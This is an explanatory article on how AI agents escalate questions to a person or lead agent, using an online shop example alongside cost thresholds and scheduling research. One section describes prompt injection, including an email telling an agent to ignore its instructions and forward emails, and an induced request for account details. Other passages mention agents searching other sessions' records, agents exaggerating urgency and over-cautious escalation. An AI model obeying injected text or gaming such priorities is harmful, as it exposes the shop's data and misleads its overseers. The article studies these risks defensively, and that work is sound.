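# Escalation channels through which AI agents ask a person or a lead agent for information

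## What an escalation channel is and why agents need one

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in a loop. It plans a step, carries it out with tools such as a browser or a payment system, looks at the result and adjusts, until it finishes or needs something from a person. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines the term in roughly this way. The agent may need a fact, a preference or permission. An escalation channel carries the agent's question to whoever can answer it and brings back the answer. A chat window in which the agent stops and types a question is one such channel. When several agents work at once for someone who is often away from the screen, the channel also needs stored messages, addresses and a way to get the person's attention.

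Message systems for software agents are older than language models. According to IBM's *What is AI agent communication?*, the US defence research agency DARPA developed KQML, a language for agent messages, in the 1990s, and FIPA-ACL built on it shortly after. Today's agents mostly write to each other in ordinary sentences. They also do a much wider range of work, so it is harder to predict what they won't know.

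### The parts, and one question from start to finish

The example throughout is an online shop. Its operations manager works with a lead agent, an AI agent that assigns tasks to other agents and answers their questions. Three subordinate agents carry out those tasks. One handles refunds, one compares suppliers and one edits the shop's code.

A principal is the person or lead agent that an agent works for and sends its questions to. The manager is the lead agent's principal, and the lead agent is the principal of the three agents below it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, uses the word in much the same way and counts an instance of Claude that directs other instances as their principal. The lead agent can instruct its subordinates, but it should treat whatever they send back as information, never as an instruction. For example,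 the refund agent can report that a customer is demanding money, but it cannot order the lead agent to pay.

Messages travel through a message server (also called a message bus), a shared program that receives, stores, routes and delivers them. With push notifications, the server delivers each message as soon as it arrives, so agents don't have to check for new ones every few seconds. In the specification of Agent2Agent, a protocol for messages between agents, Google uses the term for an update that the server sends to a web address the receiver has supplied. Google intends these updates for long tasks and for receivers that do not stay connected.

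The shop also keeps grants, which are recorded permissions from named people. Each grant states what an agent may do, within what limits and until when. The manager's grant to the refund agent lets it pay refunds of up to $50 per order until the end of January. Only the manager can approve larger refunds.

In a routine case, the shop cuts its return window from 30 days to 14 on 1 December. A customer who ordered an espresso machine on 29 November and received it on 4 December wants to return it on 20 December.

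1. The refund agent looks for the rule. Both versions of the return policy are in its files, but neither settles whether the date of the order or the date of delivery decides which version applies.
2. It writes a request, which is a message in which a subordinate agent asks its principal for information or a decision. The request names the order, describes the gap and asks which return policy applies.
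3. The message server stores the request under a number of its own and looks up the refund agent's principal, which is the lead agent.
4. The server sends the lead agent a push notification.
5. The refund agent sets the espresso machine aside and carries on with other refunds.
6. The lead agent searches the manager's notes and finds a line from November: orders placed before 1 December keep the old window. It sends that back under the same number and adds where it found the line.
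7. The server stores the answer and pushes it to the refund agent.
8. The refund agent reopens the case and concludes that the customer is in time.

If the lead agent had found nothing in the notes, it would have sent its own request to the manager, and the refund agent's request would have stayed open in the meantime. Agent2Agent has a task state called "input-required" for this kind of wait. According to the teaching pages of VIPS, the agent pauses, asks its question and resumes when the caller replies. In the shop, the pause delays only one refund, and the agent can work on the others.

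### Four kinds of message

The customer is due $120, which is more than the refund agent may pay by itself, so it has to use the escalation channel again, this time to ask for approval rather than a fact.

When an agent asks "Which return policy applies?", the reply gives it information but doesn't change what it is allowed to do. "May I refund $120 on this order?" is a request for approval, meaning a principal's consent to one specified action. A principal who answers the policy question has not consented to the refund. If the refund agent read "the old window applies" as permission to pay, it would be treating the manager as having approved an amount that no message had mentioned.

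Two other kinds of message, notices and alarms, don't ask for anything. A notice reports routine news, such as that the code agent has finished moving the shop's order records to a new database, and the manager can read it on Friday. An alarm reports that something may be wrong, such as "this customer's email tells me to ignore my instructions", and it loses most of its value if it sits until Friday under a pile of notices. Approval requests can also be overlooked when there are too many messages. Anthropic has found that users sometimes tune out permission prompts when a task brings up dozens of them.

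Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports why Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stopped in 500,000 completed turns, as classified by Claude. In 35% of them, it stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, in 21% to gather test results or diagnostic information, in 13% to clear up a vague or incomplete instruction, and in only 11% to get approval or confirmation before an action. A channel that handled only approvals would therefore leave out most of these requests. The figures are a model's own classifications and come from one product that people use mainly for software, so the shares at a shop could be quite different.

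In 12% of the turns in those figures, the agent stopped to ask for missing credentials, tokens or access. The shop does better to treat a message like "What is the password for the supplier portal?" as a request for approval, because whoever answers it gives the agent the power to act. A system that sorts messages by their grammar would instead file it as a question.

### Why the instructions run out

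The manager could prevent some requests by writing better instructions. One more sentence in the return policy would have prevented the request about the espresso machine.

Many gaps in what an agent knows come to light only once work is under way. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that files receipts from a business trip. When the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent realizes that there is a cap, that it does not know the figure, and that there may be other rules it has not seen. No one can fill other gaps in advance, because the answers do not exist yet. The manager may have no view on whether to prefer a cheap supplier with slow delivery until the supplier agent comes back with two real offers. A large share of Claude Code's stops present a choice, which suggests that such cases are common.

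Even when a person states what they want, the agent may misunderstand it. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) argue that people and agents need two-way communication before, during and after a task, so that each can check what the other has understood. In one of their examples, an agent sets out to fix a software bug but misses the requirement that the fix must still work with older versions.

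Longer tasks give agents more occasions to need information they don't have. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) examines the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other office work. The study used a model to estimate how long requests would have taken an experienced person. In a sample of individual users, the share who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

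Telling the refund agent everything it might ever need would also be risky, because the manager would have to give supplier contracts and account details to a program that reads strangers' emails all day.

An agent that lacks a fact and has no channel for requesting it can guess. In *Proceed Without Asking*, the blogger elliotmilco describes growing irritation with Claude Code, which kept doing things nobody had approved. Its built-in instructions contained a passage telling it to go ahead with reversible actions because the user was not watching and could not answer mid-task. That instruction is sensible when the user is away, but this user was at the keyboard. This is one user's experience, and the passage seems to appear only in some configurations. In the shop, the refund agent might guess that the 14-day window applies because it is the current one, and turn away a customer who was entitled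 to the money.

The agent can also stall. It stops, leaves its question in a thread that nobody has open, and the customer waits.

The agent can also search elsewhere, which is often the right choice. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, point out that a missing product specification may be in the records of earlier orders, and that a software project's tests or issue history may already settle how a feature should behave. But a search can find only what somebody has written down, and it can take the agent into places it shouldn't go. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) mentions agents that tried to get information from other agents' parallel runs, including by searching a database of other sessions in 72 of about 43,000 recorded runs.

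### One person, several agents

A person who runs a single agent and watches it work has little need for a message server, so the case for one depends on how many people run several agents at once. The Codex study has the best numbers on this. Johnston and colleagues counted agents as concurrent when they worked in separate threads and their turns overlapped by at least 30 seconds. In the week before 11 June 2026, 63.9% of individual users and 67.4% of users in outside organisations never ran two agents at once, and most of the others never ran more than two. But more than 10% of users ran three or more concurrently at some point in a week.

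Among OpenAI's own staff, the pattern is almost the reverse. Only 10.7% kept to one agent at a time, and 28.6% had five or more running at some point in the week. Staff at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, which is possible only with several agents running at once. OpenAI's employees have no usage limits and know the models unusually well, and the study does not present them as typical, but they do show how people use agents without those constraints. Weekly users of Codex also grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, so even if only a minority run several agents at once, that is now a lot of people. The shop's manager, who has three subordinate agents working, is one of them.

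Wang and colleagues illustrate what happens next with two Codex agents that work for the same person. One has to produce a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone to use for the start and end of each day. The other is writing a checkout page and needs to know whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both have paused, and although the person could probably answer both questions in under a minute, neither task can continue until three if that person is in a meeting until then. Answering questions also takes effort. In Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026), heavy users said that supervising several fast-moving agents left them "mentally fried". A lead agent takes over part of that load by answering from what the manager has already decided, as it did with the espresso machine.

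### What an attacker can get through the channel

Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in material an agent reads so that the agent will follow the attacker's instructions. The researcher Simon Willison coined the term in 2022, according to VentureBeat. The attack works because a language model receives both its principal's instructions and the contents of a stranger's email as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. In an example from Anthropic, an agent searching a user's inbox finds a message telling it to disregard its earlier instructions and forward the last ten emails to an outside address. A vulnerable model might do it. Users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, have reported injections that led to data breaches, according to Fortune (2026). Developers train models to recognise such text and monitor traffic for it, but Anthropic acknowledges that even its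 combined defences do not guarantee protection.

An outsider would gain little from the refund agent alone, which can see orders and return policies and pay out $50. The manager has the supplier prices, customer records, passwords and authority to approve large payments. The outsider can't contact the manager directly, but could do so through the refund agent, which reads the outsider's emails and has an escalation channel to the manager.

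The attacker therefore only needs to make the agent ask a question, which breaks no rule. For example, an email from a customer might claim that the bank has rejected a refund and that the shop's staff must confirm the full account details on file before a second attempt. The refund agent may well pass this up as an ordinary question. This would be an induced request, meaning one that an agent sends because an attacker, or another compromised agent, influenced it. It would arrive with a proper number, from an agent the lead agent knows, and be worded as courteously as the question about the espresso machine. The message server could correctly confirm that the refund agent sent it.

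A principal needs the provenance of the two requests to tell them apart. Provenance is the record of which sources and events led to a message or claim. The question about the return window came from an order record and two versions of the shop's policy, while the one about the account details came from a single email from someone outside the shop.

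## Deciding when an agent should ask

Every request takes up its reader's time, so an agent that asks about everything saves its principal little work, but one that never asks makes mistakes that somebody has to fix. If the shop can measure the burden of answering requests and the burden of mistakes in the same unit, such as minutes of the manager's time, a short calculation shows when the agent should ask.

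### The cost threshold

Suppose the refund agent has settled on an action and puts the chance that the action is right at p. Asking costs the same whatever the answer turns out to be. Acting costs nothing if the agent is right, and the full cost of an error if it is wrong, so on average it costs (1 − p) × cost of an error. Asking is cheaper when

cost of asking < (1 − p) × cost of an error,

which rearranges to

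p < 1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error).

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this threshold has a lower expected cost than any other if the agent's estimate of p is accurate.

If a question takes two minutes of the manager's time and a wrong decision takes 30 minutes to sort out, the agent should act without asking only when its confidence is above 1 − 2/30, or 93.3%. An agent that is 90% sure should ask, because acting would lead to an average of three minutes spent fixing mistakes, while asking takes two. At 95% it should act, since that average falls to a minute and a half. If mistakes took four minutes to fix instead of 30, the threshold would drop to 50%.

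An agent that is overconfident by ten points reports 93.3% when its true chance of being right is 83.3%. Even with the correct threshold, it acts in every case where its true chance is between 83.3% and 93.3%, when it should ask. At the bottom of that range, acting loses five minutes on average, while asking takes two. An agent that is ten points underconfident never reports more than 90%, so it asks about everything, including cases it is certain to get right. That wastes at most two minutes a case. In this example, overconfidence can waste more time than underconfidence in a single case, but the total depends on how many cases fall into each range.

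The estimate p concerns the action, and an agent can be sure which action is right while unsure of the facts behind it. If the customer had asked on 10 December to return the espresso machine, both versions of the return policy would have required a refund. The refund agent would have had no reason to ask which version applied, even if it was completely unsure.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds this into a more general rule. For each question it might ask, the agent considers the possible answers, works out the best action after each one, and averages the values of those actions. The question's value is the amount by which this average exceeds the value of the best action available now. The agent asks the most valuable question if its value exceeds the penalty for asking, and otherwise acts.

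The rule was tested with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, with details removed from the shopping orders ("buy a t-shirt", with no size or colour). Without any tuning, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, including confidence thresholds, in 18 of 20 conditions. The model still supplies all the probabilities, so the rule will undervalue questions if the model is overconfident.

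If the shop can't put a dollar figure on an error, it could choose an error rate it will tolerate and use past cases to find the confidence level that achieves it. *LoMASA* (2026) does this for an assistant that prepares sales quotes and passes doubtful cases to a person. An agent should also escalate some requests regardless of its confidence. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that contact people, has a confidence threshold, but it also requires contact before irreversible actions such as transferring money, and when an agent is stuck in a loop or has used up its allowance of steps. The refund agent may be 99% sure that a $120 refund is due, but it still needs the manager's approval because it is authorized to refund only up to $50.

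### Whether models behave this way

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families, on recorded human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A fifth set, of moral dilemmas, served as a secondary check. Each model made its prediction first, then chose in a second turn whether to implement it or escalate to a human.

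To separate a model's caution from its estimate of its own accuracy, the researchers usually told it how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, and called this its implicit threshold.

The implicit thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even with perfect accuracy. Caution did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger Qwen3.5 model was more cautious than the smaller one (81% against 56%), but GPT-5-mini was far less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano (53% against 91%).

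A threshold of 53% suits a business in which an error costs about twice as much as a question, but in the shop an error costs fifteen times as much. The models had no information about costs at this stage, so none of these figures is wrong in itself. If the manager replaced one model with another from the same company, the refund agent could go from asking about nearly everything to asking about very little.

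The researchers then left out the accuracy figure and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 pairings of a model with a type of case (66%). Averages can hide large errors in these estimates. GPT-5-mini's inferred accuracy was 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on some loan cases and overestimated it by as much as 27 on some Wikipedia comments. The method assumes that a model escalates for the same reasons with and without the figure, so the individual gaps are less certain than the general pattern.

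Instructions helped somewhat. With errors penalized four times as heavily as escalations, the right choice was to escalate when the chance of being correct was below 75%. The researchers counted how often two of the models' choices matched this threshold.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Plus a statement of the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
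| Plus more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Plus both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone did not improve Qwen's decisions overall, because its predictions improved but it also escalated less, and the two effects cancelled out. It needed both to be told the costs and to be able to reason about them. Telling the refund agent that a mistake costs fifteen times as much as a question takes little effort and is probably worthwhile, but these figures suggest the agent would still make many wrong choices.

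Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired behaviour, produced a far better score. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that showed how to read the accuracy figure from the prompt, compute the error rate, multiply it by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of asking. The trained model chose correctly in 98% to 100% of cases, even on the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

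This result depends on the accuracy figure in the prompt. When the researchers removed it, the score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but used an accuracy it had made up, typically between 75% and 85%. At the cost ratio of four, where the choice depends on the exact figure, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. In the shop, where the threshold is 93.3%, such a model would ask about every case and might appear careful.

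The training had taught it to apply the rule, but the shop would still have to supply p, for example from the record of past cases. If the manager has upheld 97 of the last 100 decisions on late deliveries and 70 of the last 100 on damaged goods, the refund agent can use those rates instead of its own opinion.

### Updating the estimate during the work

An agent may start a task confident and run into trouble halfway. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies a cheap junior model that keeps updating its estimate of the chance that its answer will be right, and hands the whole task to a stronger senior model if that estimate falls too low. The shop's refund agent could hand off tasks in the same way to a lead agent that runs on a better model.

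The revision follows Bayes' rule. At each step the junior model produces a signal, such as how evenly it spreads its probabilities over the possible next words. Uncertainty about wording does not by itself mean that the answer is wrong, so earlier runs with known outcomes are used to measure how common each signal is in successes and in failures. If the junior starts with a 60% chance of success, the odds are 1.5 to 1. A signal three times as common in failures would cut those odds to 0.5 to 1 (33%), while one twice as common in successes would raise them to 3 to 1 (75%).

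The threshold extends the basic rule in two ways, since the senior model can also be wrong and finishing the work costs something. The junior should hand over when its chance of success is below

q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L.

Here q is the chance that the senior model answers correctly, γ is the cost of handing over, L is the cost of a wrong answer, T − t is the number of steps left, and κ is the cost of each step. If the senior model is always right and no steps are left, the formula reduces to the basic rule. If the lead agent is right only 95% of the time, the shop's threshold falls from 93.3% to 88.3%, because asking is less useful when the answer may be wrong.

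This formula compares handing over now with finishing alone. It leaves out the option of taking one more step before deciding, which may be better if the next signal is likely to be informative. Shaikh therefore also computes the best threshold for each step, working backwards from the last.

In a simulation of 40,000 queries, the junior model was right 60% of the time and the senior 90%. With the simple formula, the junior handed over far too early, passing on 62% of queries at the first step, and the system reached 93.4% accuracy. The backward calculation reached 96.0% while handing over only 40% of queries, at lower cost. A single constant threshold, tuned by hand, did almost as well, at 95.8%. The combined system beats the senior model only because the simulated senior is as good on hard queries as on easy ones, and Shaikh warns against drawing conclusions from that result.

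The simulation also showed that the method can't catch failures that look like successes. When Shaikh made 30% of the failures give the same signals as successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the junior handed over less often because those cases looked likely to succeed. Changing the threshold can't fix this, since no threshold can separate cases with the same signals.

A separate check used two real models on 257 short programming tasks, with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B as the junior and the 7B version as the senior. The junior solved 62.3% of the tasks and the senior 80.9%, but the senior could solve only 54 of the 97 tasks the junior failed. With a constant threshold, handing a task to the senior partway through the junior's attempt reached about 75% accuracy and generated 30% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models produce) than letting the junior finish before deciding. This saving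 counts tokens from both models equally, although the senior's take more computation to produce. The check covers only one pair of models on one set of tasks and does not test the backward calculation.

Results are less encouraging for longer tasks. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models state their confidence at every step while doing web research and answering expert-level questions. They measured how often a run that eventually succeeded had higher confidence than one that failed, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Stated confidence scored 0.85 at the end of the run, but no signal they tried scored above 0.60 at the halfway point. This is probably because agents change approach during a run, and doubt about an abandoned approach does little to predict whether the next one will work. On one benchmark, 87% of runs included at least one such change, and the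 average was 8.5 per run.

In Kaddour, Patel and colleagues' *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), the models watching programming work progress lost about as much confidence on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that most OpenAI models became slightly better at predicting success as they went along, while Claude models became worse at it and more overconfident.

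Shaikh's signal was also weakest at the start and strongest at the end, so the studies disagree less than they seem to. There are few chances to change direction while writing a short function. I expect a vague drop in confidence to be a poor reason for the shop's code agent to interrupt anyone in the middle of a long job.

An agent has good reason to ask when it finds a specific gap, such as two versions of a policy, neither of which settles the case, or when it has low confidence in its finished work before that work goes live.

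Models can be far too confident even when judging finished work. Kaddour's team had models review completed patches on 100 programming tasks. GPT-5.2 Codex gave its patches a 73% chance of working on average, but only 35% worked. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77%, and 22% worked. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs instead of checking for correctness lowered the estimates by up to 15 percentage points. With GPT, though, it lowered them equally for good and bad patches, and a statistical correction of the original estimates brought them closer to the true success rate. But if a model with a 35% success rate can't tell its good patches from its bad ones, an accurate estimate is about 35% for every patch, and under the cost threshold they would all go to the manager.

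Training may make an agent better at predicting its own failures. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for stating a confidence at each step that matched the eventual outcome. In simulated household tasks, the average gap between confidence and success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model mostly learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail. It remained much weaker at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Recognising which tasks it will fail is the more useful skill for an agent that has to decide before it starts whether to ask.

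### Searching for the answer

Besides acting or asking, the agent can often search for the missing fact. Suppose a search takes the equivalent of half a minute and succeeds half the time, and the agent asks the two-minute question if it fails. The average is 0.5 + 0.5 × 2, or one and a half minutes, so the agent should search first. If the search fails, the agent has to decide whether to search again.

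Wang and colleagues work this out for a case much like that of the supplier agent, which needs to know the longest delivery time the manager will accept. The limit may be written down in an earlier order. Let p now stand for the chance that it is in the records at all, and α for the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / [1 − p + p(1 − α)^k].

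The denominator is the total probability that k searches fail, either because the limit isn't in the records or because it is there and the agent missed it k times. Each failure makes it more likely that the limit isn't in the records, so another search is less likely to find it.

Their main result here concerns a blocked agent, meaning one that has finished everything it can do without the missing fact. It needs two thresholds, both counted in failed searches. One settles when it should ask, and the other when it should stop searching while its question waits for an answer. The second threshold comes from a simple comparison. Another search is worthwhile as long as

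q(k) × (cost of answering + cost of the expected wait) > cost of a search.

In the model's example, each period of delay costs 1, an answer costs 1 and a search costs 0.1. The person is available in half of all periods, so the expected wait is two periods, and an answer plus the wait costs 3. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the agent should keep searching while its chance of success is above 3.3%. When the agent should ask depends on the cost of interrupting the person at the time the question arrives, which is separate from the cost of answering.

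| Failed searches | Chance the next one succeeds | Ask now if the interruption costs at most | Keep searching while the question waits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 1.60 | Yes |
| 1 | 21.4% | 3.06 | Yes |
| 2 | 13.6% | 5.96 | Yes |
| 3 | 7.9% | 11.72 | Yes |
| 4 | 4.3% | 23.00 | Yes |
| 5 | 2.2% | 46.13 | No |
| 6 | 1.1% | 93.07 | No |

If the penalty for interrupting is 1.5, the agent should ask at once and keep searching until the answer comes or five searches have failed. If the penalty is 8, it should search three times before asking. If the penalty is 60, it should search six times before asking, which is more than it would search after asking, because a successful search before asking avoids the interruption.

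### Other work, and questions the agent can take back

Wang and colleagues show that having other work to do can be a reason for an agent to ask its question sooner. Suppose the supplier agent still has to work out each supplier's total price including shipping, which doesn't depend on the delivery limit. If it asks about the limit now, the manager may answer while it calculates those prices, whereas searching for the limit first would delay the calculation.

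They illustrate this with an example in which a single search settles whether the limit is in the records, there is a 50% chance that it is, and an interruption costs 1. The other costs are as before. For an agent with nothing else to do, searching first costs 3.10 on average and asking first costs 3.30. For an agent with one period of other work, searching first costs 3.60 and asking first costs 3.55. The busy agent should therefore ask straight away, which raises the chance that the manager ends up answering from 50% to 75%.

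Asking first is better here only because the agent can withdraw its question. If the manager is away, the agent searches in the meantime, and if it finds the limit, it withdraws the question before anyone has spent time on an answer. If asking meant stopping the search and waiting, asking first would cost the busy agent 4.00 and searching first would cost it 3.60, so it would search first.

Allowing withdrawal lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55 and raises the chance that the manager has to answer from 50% to 75%. The agent sends more questions because it can withdraw them. The extra interruptions add 0.50 to the total and the extra answers add 0.25, but finishing the work sooner subtracts 0.75 and searching less subtracts 0.05.

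The saving is small, and the researchers chose the example to show the effect. They also tested a wide range of settings in which an agent could search repeatedly, and in at least 88% of them, one more unit of other work raised the expected number of answers. Withdrawal lowered the cost in every setting, by 1.9% to 6.6% on average depending on the conditions, and in 19% to 40% of settings it also raised the number of answers. A manager who judged the supplier agent by how seldom it asked could therefore end up with slower work at a higher total cost.

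The model assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct, and that the agent never acts on a guess. Real records can be out of date. For example, the supplier agent might find a delivery limit in an order from last spring, when the manager has since changed that limit. The agent also needs reasonable estimates of how often such facts are in the records and how often the manager is available, which the shop can get only by logging searches and replies. Finally, the model assumes the manager answers only one agent, but in the shop an early question from the supplier agent can delay the answer to a question from the refund agent.

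## Sharing one principal among many agents

When several agents share a principal, a person or program must decide which question the principal answers next and whether one agent should search a little longer so that another gets its answer sooner.

Researchers weighed the burden of demanding a person's attention long before language models. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz argued that software should use decision theory to choose between acting alone and involving the user. In 2002, Paul Scerri and colleagues modelled teams that hand decisions to a person without knowing how long the reply will take. Wang and colleagues, who cite both, study several agents that compete for the same person's attention.

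### The manager's queue

The model divides time into periods, each long enough for one search or one unit of other work. In each period, the person is available with probability a and, if available, can answer at most one question. The person can answer waiting questions in any order. As before, an agent can withdraw its question if it finds the answer first.

Each unfinished task has a delay weight, the penalty for each period of delay. A central controller sees every task and tries to keep the total penalty low.

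An obvious approach is to give each question a score, from its urgency and the agent's chance of finding the answer itself, and have the person answer the highest score first. Wang and colleagues prove that no score computed from one task alone can always pick the right question. Their counterexample has three tasks, which could be these questions in the shop:

| | Question | Delay weight | Chance that a search finds the answer |
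|---|---|---|---|
| A | Code agent: which tax rate should the checkout apply to gift cards? | 4 | 75% |
| B | Supplier agent: is a ten-day delivery time acceptable? | 1 | 10% |
| C | Refund agent: should a customer who missed the return window by a day get store credit? | 0.5 | 0% |

The manager is available in every period, and no agent has other work to do. A search costs 0.01 and shows for certain whether the answer is on file. Interrupting the manager costs 0.05, and an answer also costs 0.05.

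Suppose only A and B are waiting. The manager answers one agent's question while the other agent searches, so the first period costs 5.11 in either order: 5 for the delay to both tasks, 0.10 for the question and 0.01 for the search. If the manager starts with A, B's search has a 90% chance of failing, which would add 1.10 to the cost. If the manager starts with B, A's search has only a 25% chance of failing, but a failure would add 4.10.

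A first: 5.11 + 0.9 × 1.10 = 6.10

B first: 5.11 + 0.25 × 4.10 = 6.135

The manager should start with A, by a narrow margin.

A third question, C, is one that only the manager can answer. C waits through the first period, and if the manager answers it in the second, it adds 1.10 to the total whether the manager started with A or B. But if the other agent's search fails, that agent's question takes the second period and C waits for a third, which adds another 0.50. This happens 90% of the time if the manager starts with A, adding 0.45 on average, and 25% of the time if the manager starts with B, adding 0.125.

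A first: 6.10 + 1.10 + 0.45 = 7.65

B first: 6.135 + 1.10 + 0.125 = 7.36

The manager should now start with B. A and B themselves have not changed, so a score computed from each task alone would rank them the same way in both cases and be wrong in one.

A simple ranking is optimal in one situation, when no agent has other work or any chance of finding its answer by searching. The person should then answer the questions in order of delay weight, highest first.

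### The price of shared attention

To measure how much two tasks get in each other's way, Wang and colleagues compare their lowest expected cost when they share a person with what they would cost if each had a person of its own. The difference is the pairwise price of shared attention:

price = cost of both tasks sharing one person − cost of the first alone − cost of the second alone.

With a manager each, A and B would cost 4.10 and 1.10. Sharing one, they cost 6.10, so the price is 0.90.

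The calculation is simpler when both agents have finished their other work and neither can find its answer by searching. Suppose the delay weights are 4 and 1, and the manager is available in half of all periods. The manager should answer the question with weight 4 first. The other question then waits two more periods on average (1/0.5) at a weight of 1 per period, so sharing the manager adds an expected weighted delay of 2. In general, the added weighted delay in this situation is the lower of the two weights divided by a, the fraction of periods in which the manager is available. If the manager were available in only a tenth of all periods, it would be 10.

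The best plan for many tasks is hard to compute, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. The researchers' Pairwise Coordination Policy approximates it by solving only problems with one or two tasks:

1. For each task, compute the lowest expected cost if it had the person to itself. For each pair, compute the price of sharing.
2. Estimate the future cost of any situation by adding up the single-task costs and the prices of all the pairs.
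3. At the start of each period, consider the possible plans. A plan states which new question to send, if any, which question the person will answer if available, and which agents will search, work or wait.
4. For each plan, add its cost in this period to the estimated cost of the situations it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Choose the plan with the lowest total, and in a tie prefer one in which the person answers a question.
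5. Carry out the plan for one period, see what happened and go back to step 3.

In the shop's example, at most two questions remain after the first answer, so the estimate is exact and the policy correctly starts with B.

The tie rule in step 4 matters because comparing questions only in pairs can miss a bottleneck. Suppose twelve agents each have nine periods of other work and a question only the manager can answer. The manager could answer any two of the questions before the agents need the answers, so in every pair, both questions seem able to wait. If the policy breaks ties by postponing, it delays all twelve questions until the manager can no longer keep up, and the total cost is 163 instead of 114. With the tie rule, the policy finds the best plan.

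### How much coordination saves

Wang and colleagues tested the policy on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each. It performed 0.07% worse than the optimum on average and 1.87% worse in the worst case.

| Alternative | Average saving from the Pairwise Coordination Policy |
|---|---|
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 18.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 30.6% |
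| The same planning method without the pairwise prices | 1.1% |

With three or four tasks, nearly all of the saving over the three simple rules comes from deciding well when each agent should search and when it should ask. The prices matter more as the number of agents grows. In a separate simulation, using them saved 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48. An organization with three subordinate agents could probably leave the prices out and lose little.

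The exception is when the person is rarely available and searching is expensive. The researchers also ran a case study in which GPT-6.1 Sol agents each had to choose the cheapest of four suppliers that met an unstated delivery limit. A script stood in for the person. In each of four settings, the researchers ran the policies on the same ten sets of four tasks. The Pairwise Coordination Policy had the lowest average cost in every setting, though it tied with two others when the person was always available and searching was expensive.

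When the person was available in a quarter of all periods and searching was expensive, the full policy saved an average of 11.2% over the version without prices. That version never searched, because a search wasn't worth its cost to any single agent. The full policy searched 3.6 times per set of tasks and asked 3.0 questions instead of 4.0, because each successful search also freed the person for the other agents. The saving varied widely (standard deviation 27.2 percentage points), but its average was close to the 9.4% the model had predicted.

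The agents in the case study recognised all 91 document packets that contained the limit and rejected all 276 that didn't. The model assumes that both the agents and the person are this reliable, but a manager who answers 40 questions in a row may not be.

Errors in the controller's estimates of search success and availability usually have little effect. But setting the availability estimate 0.2 too low raised the policy's average gap from the optimum to 0.74% and its largest gap to 10.3%, and the version without prices did better. In the shop, a week of holiday would be enough to distort an estimate based on the manager's past replies.

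Every subordinate agent in the shop sends its questions to the lead agent, so the lead agent could act as the central controller. It would have to rely on what the agents report about their own tasks, and the model doesn't account for agents that exaggerate. An agent that reports a delay weight of 4 instead of its true weight of 1 gets its answer sooner and makes the other agents wait longer.

The penalty for an interruption may be the hardest input to set. The synthetic cases used a penalty of 0.1 per interruption and between 0.5 and 4 per period of delay, depending on the task. A manager in the middle of difficult work might set the interruption penalty much higher, which would change the savings in the table.

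### What happens to the person

Anthropic's study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), gives the most detailed account of people working this way. It reports that by August 2026 agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person.

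That figure shows how scarce people's attention is, but it doesn't measure how much harm the waiting does. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent does the business little harm if its task can wait until tomorrow.

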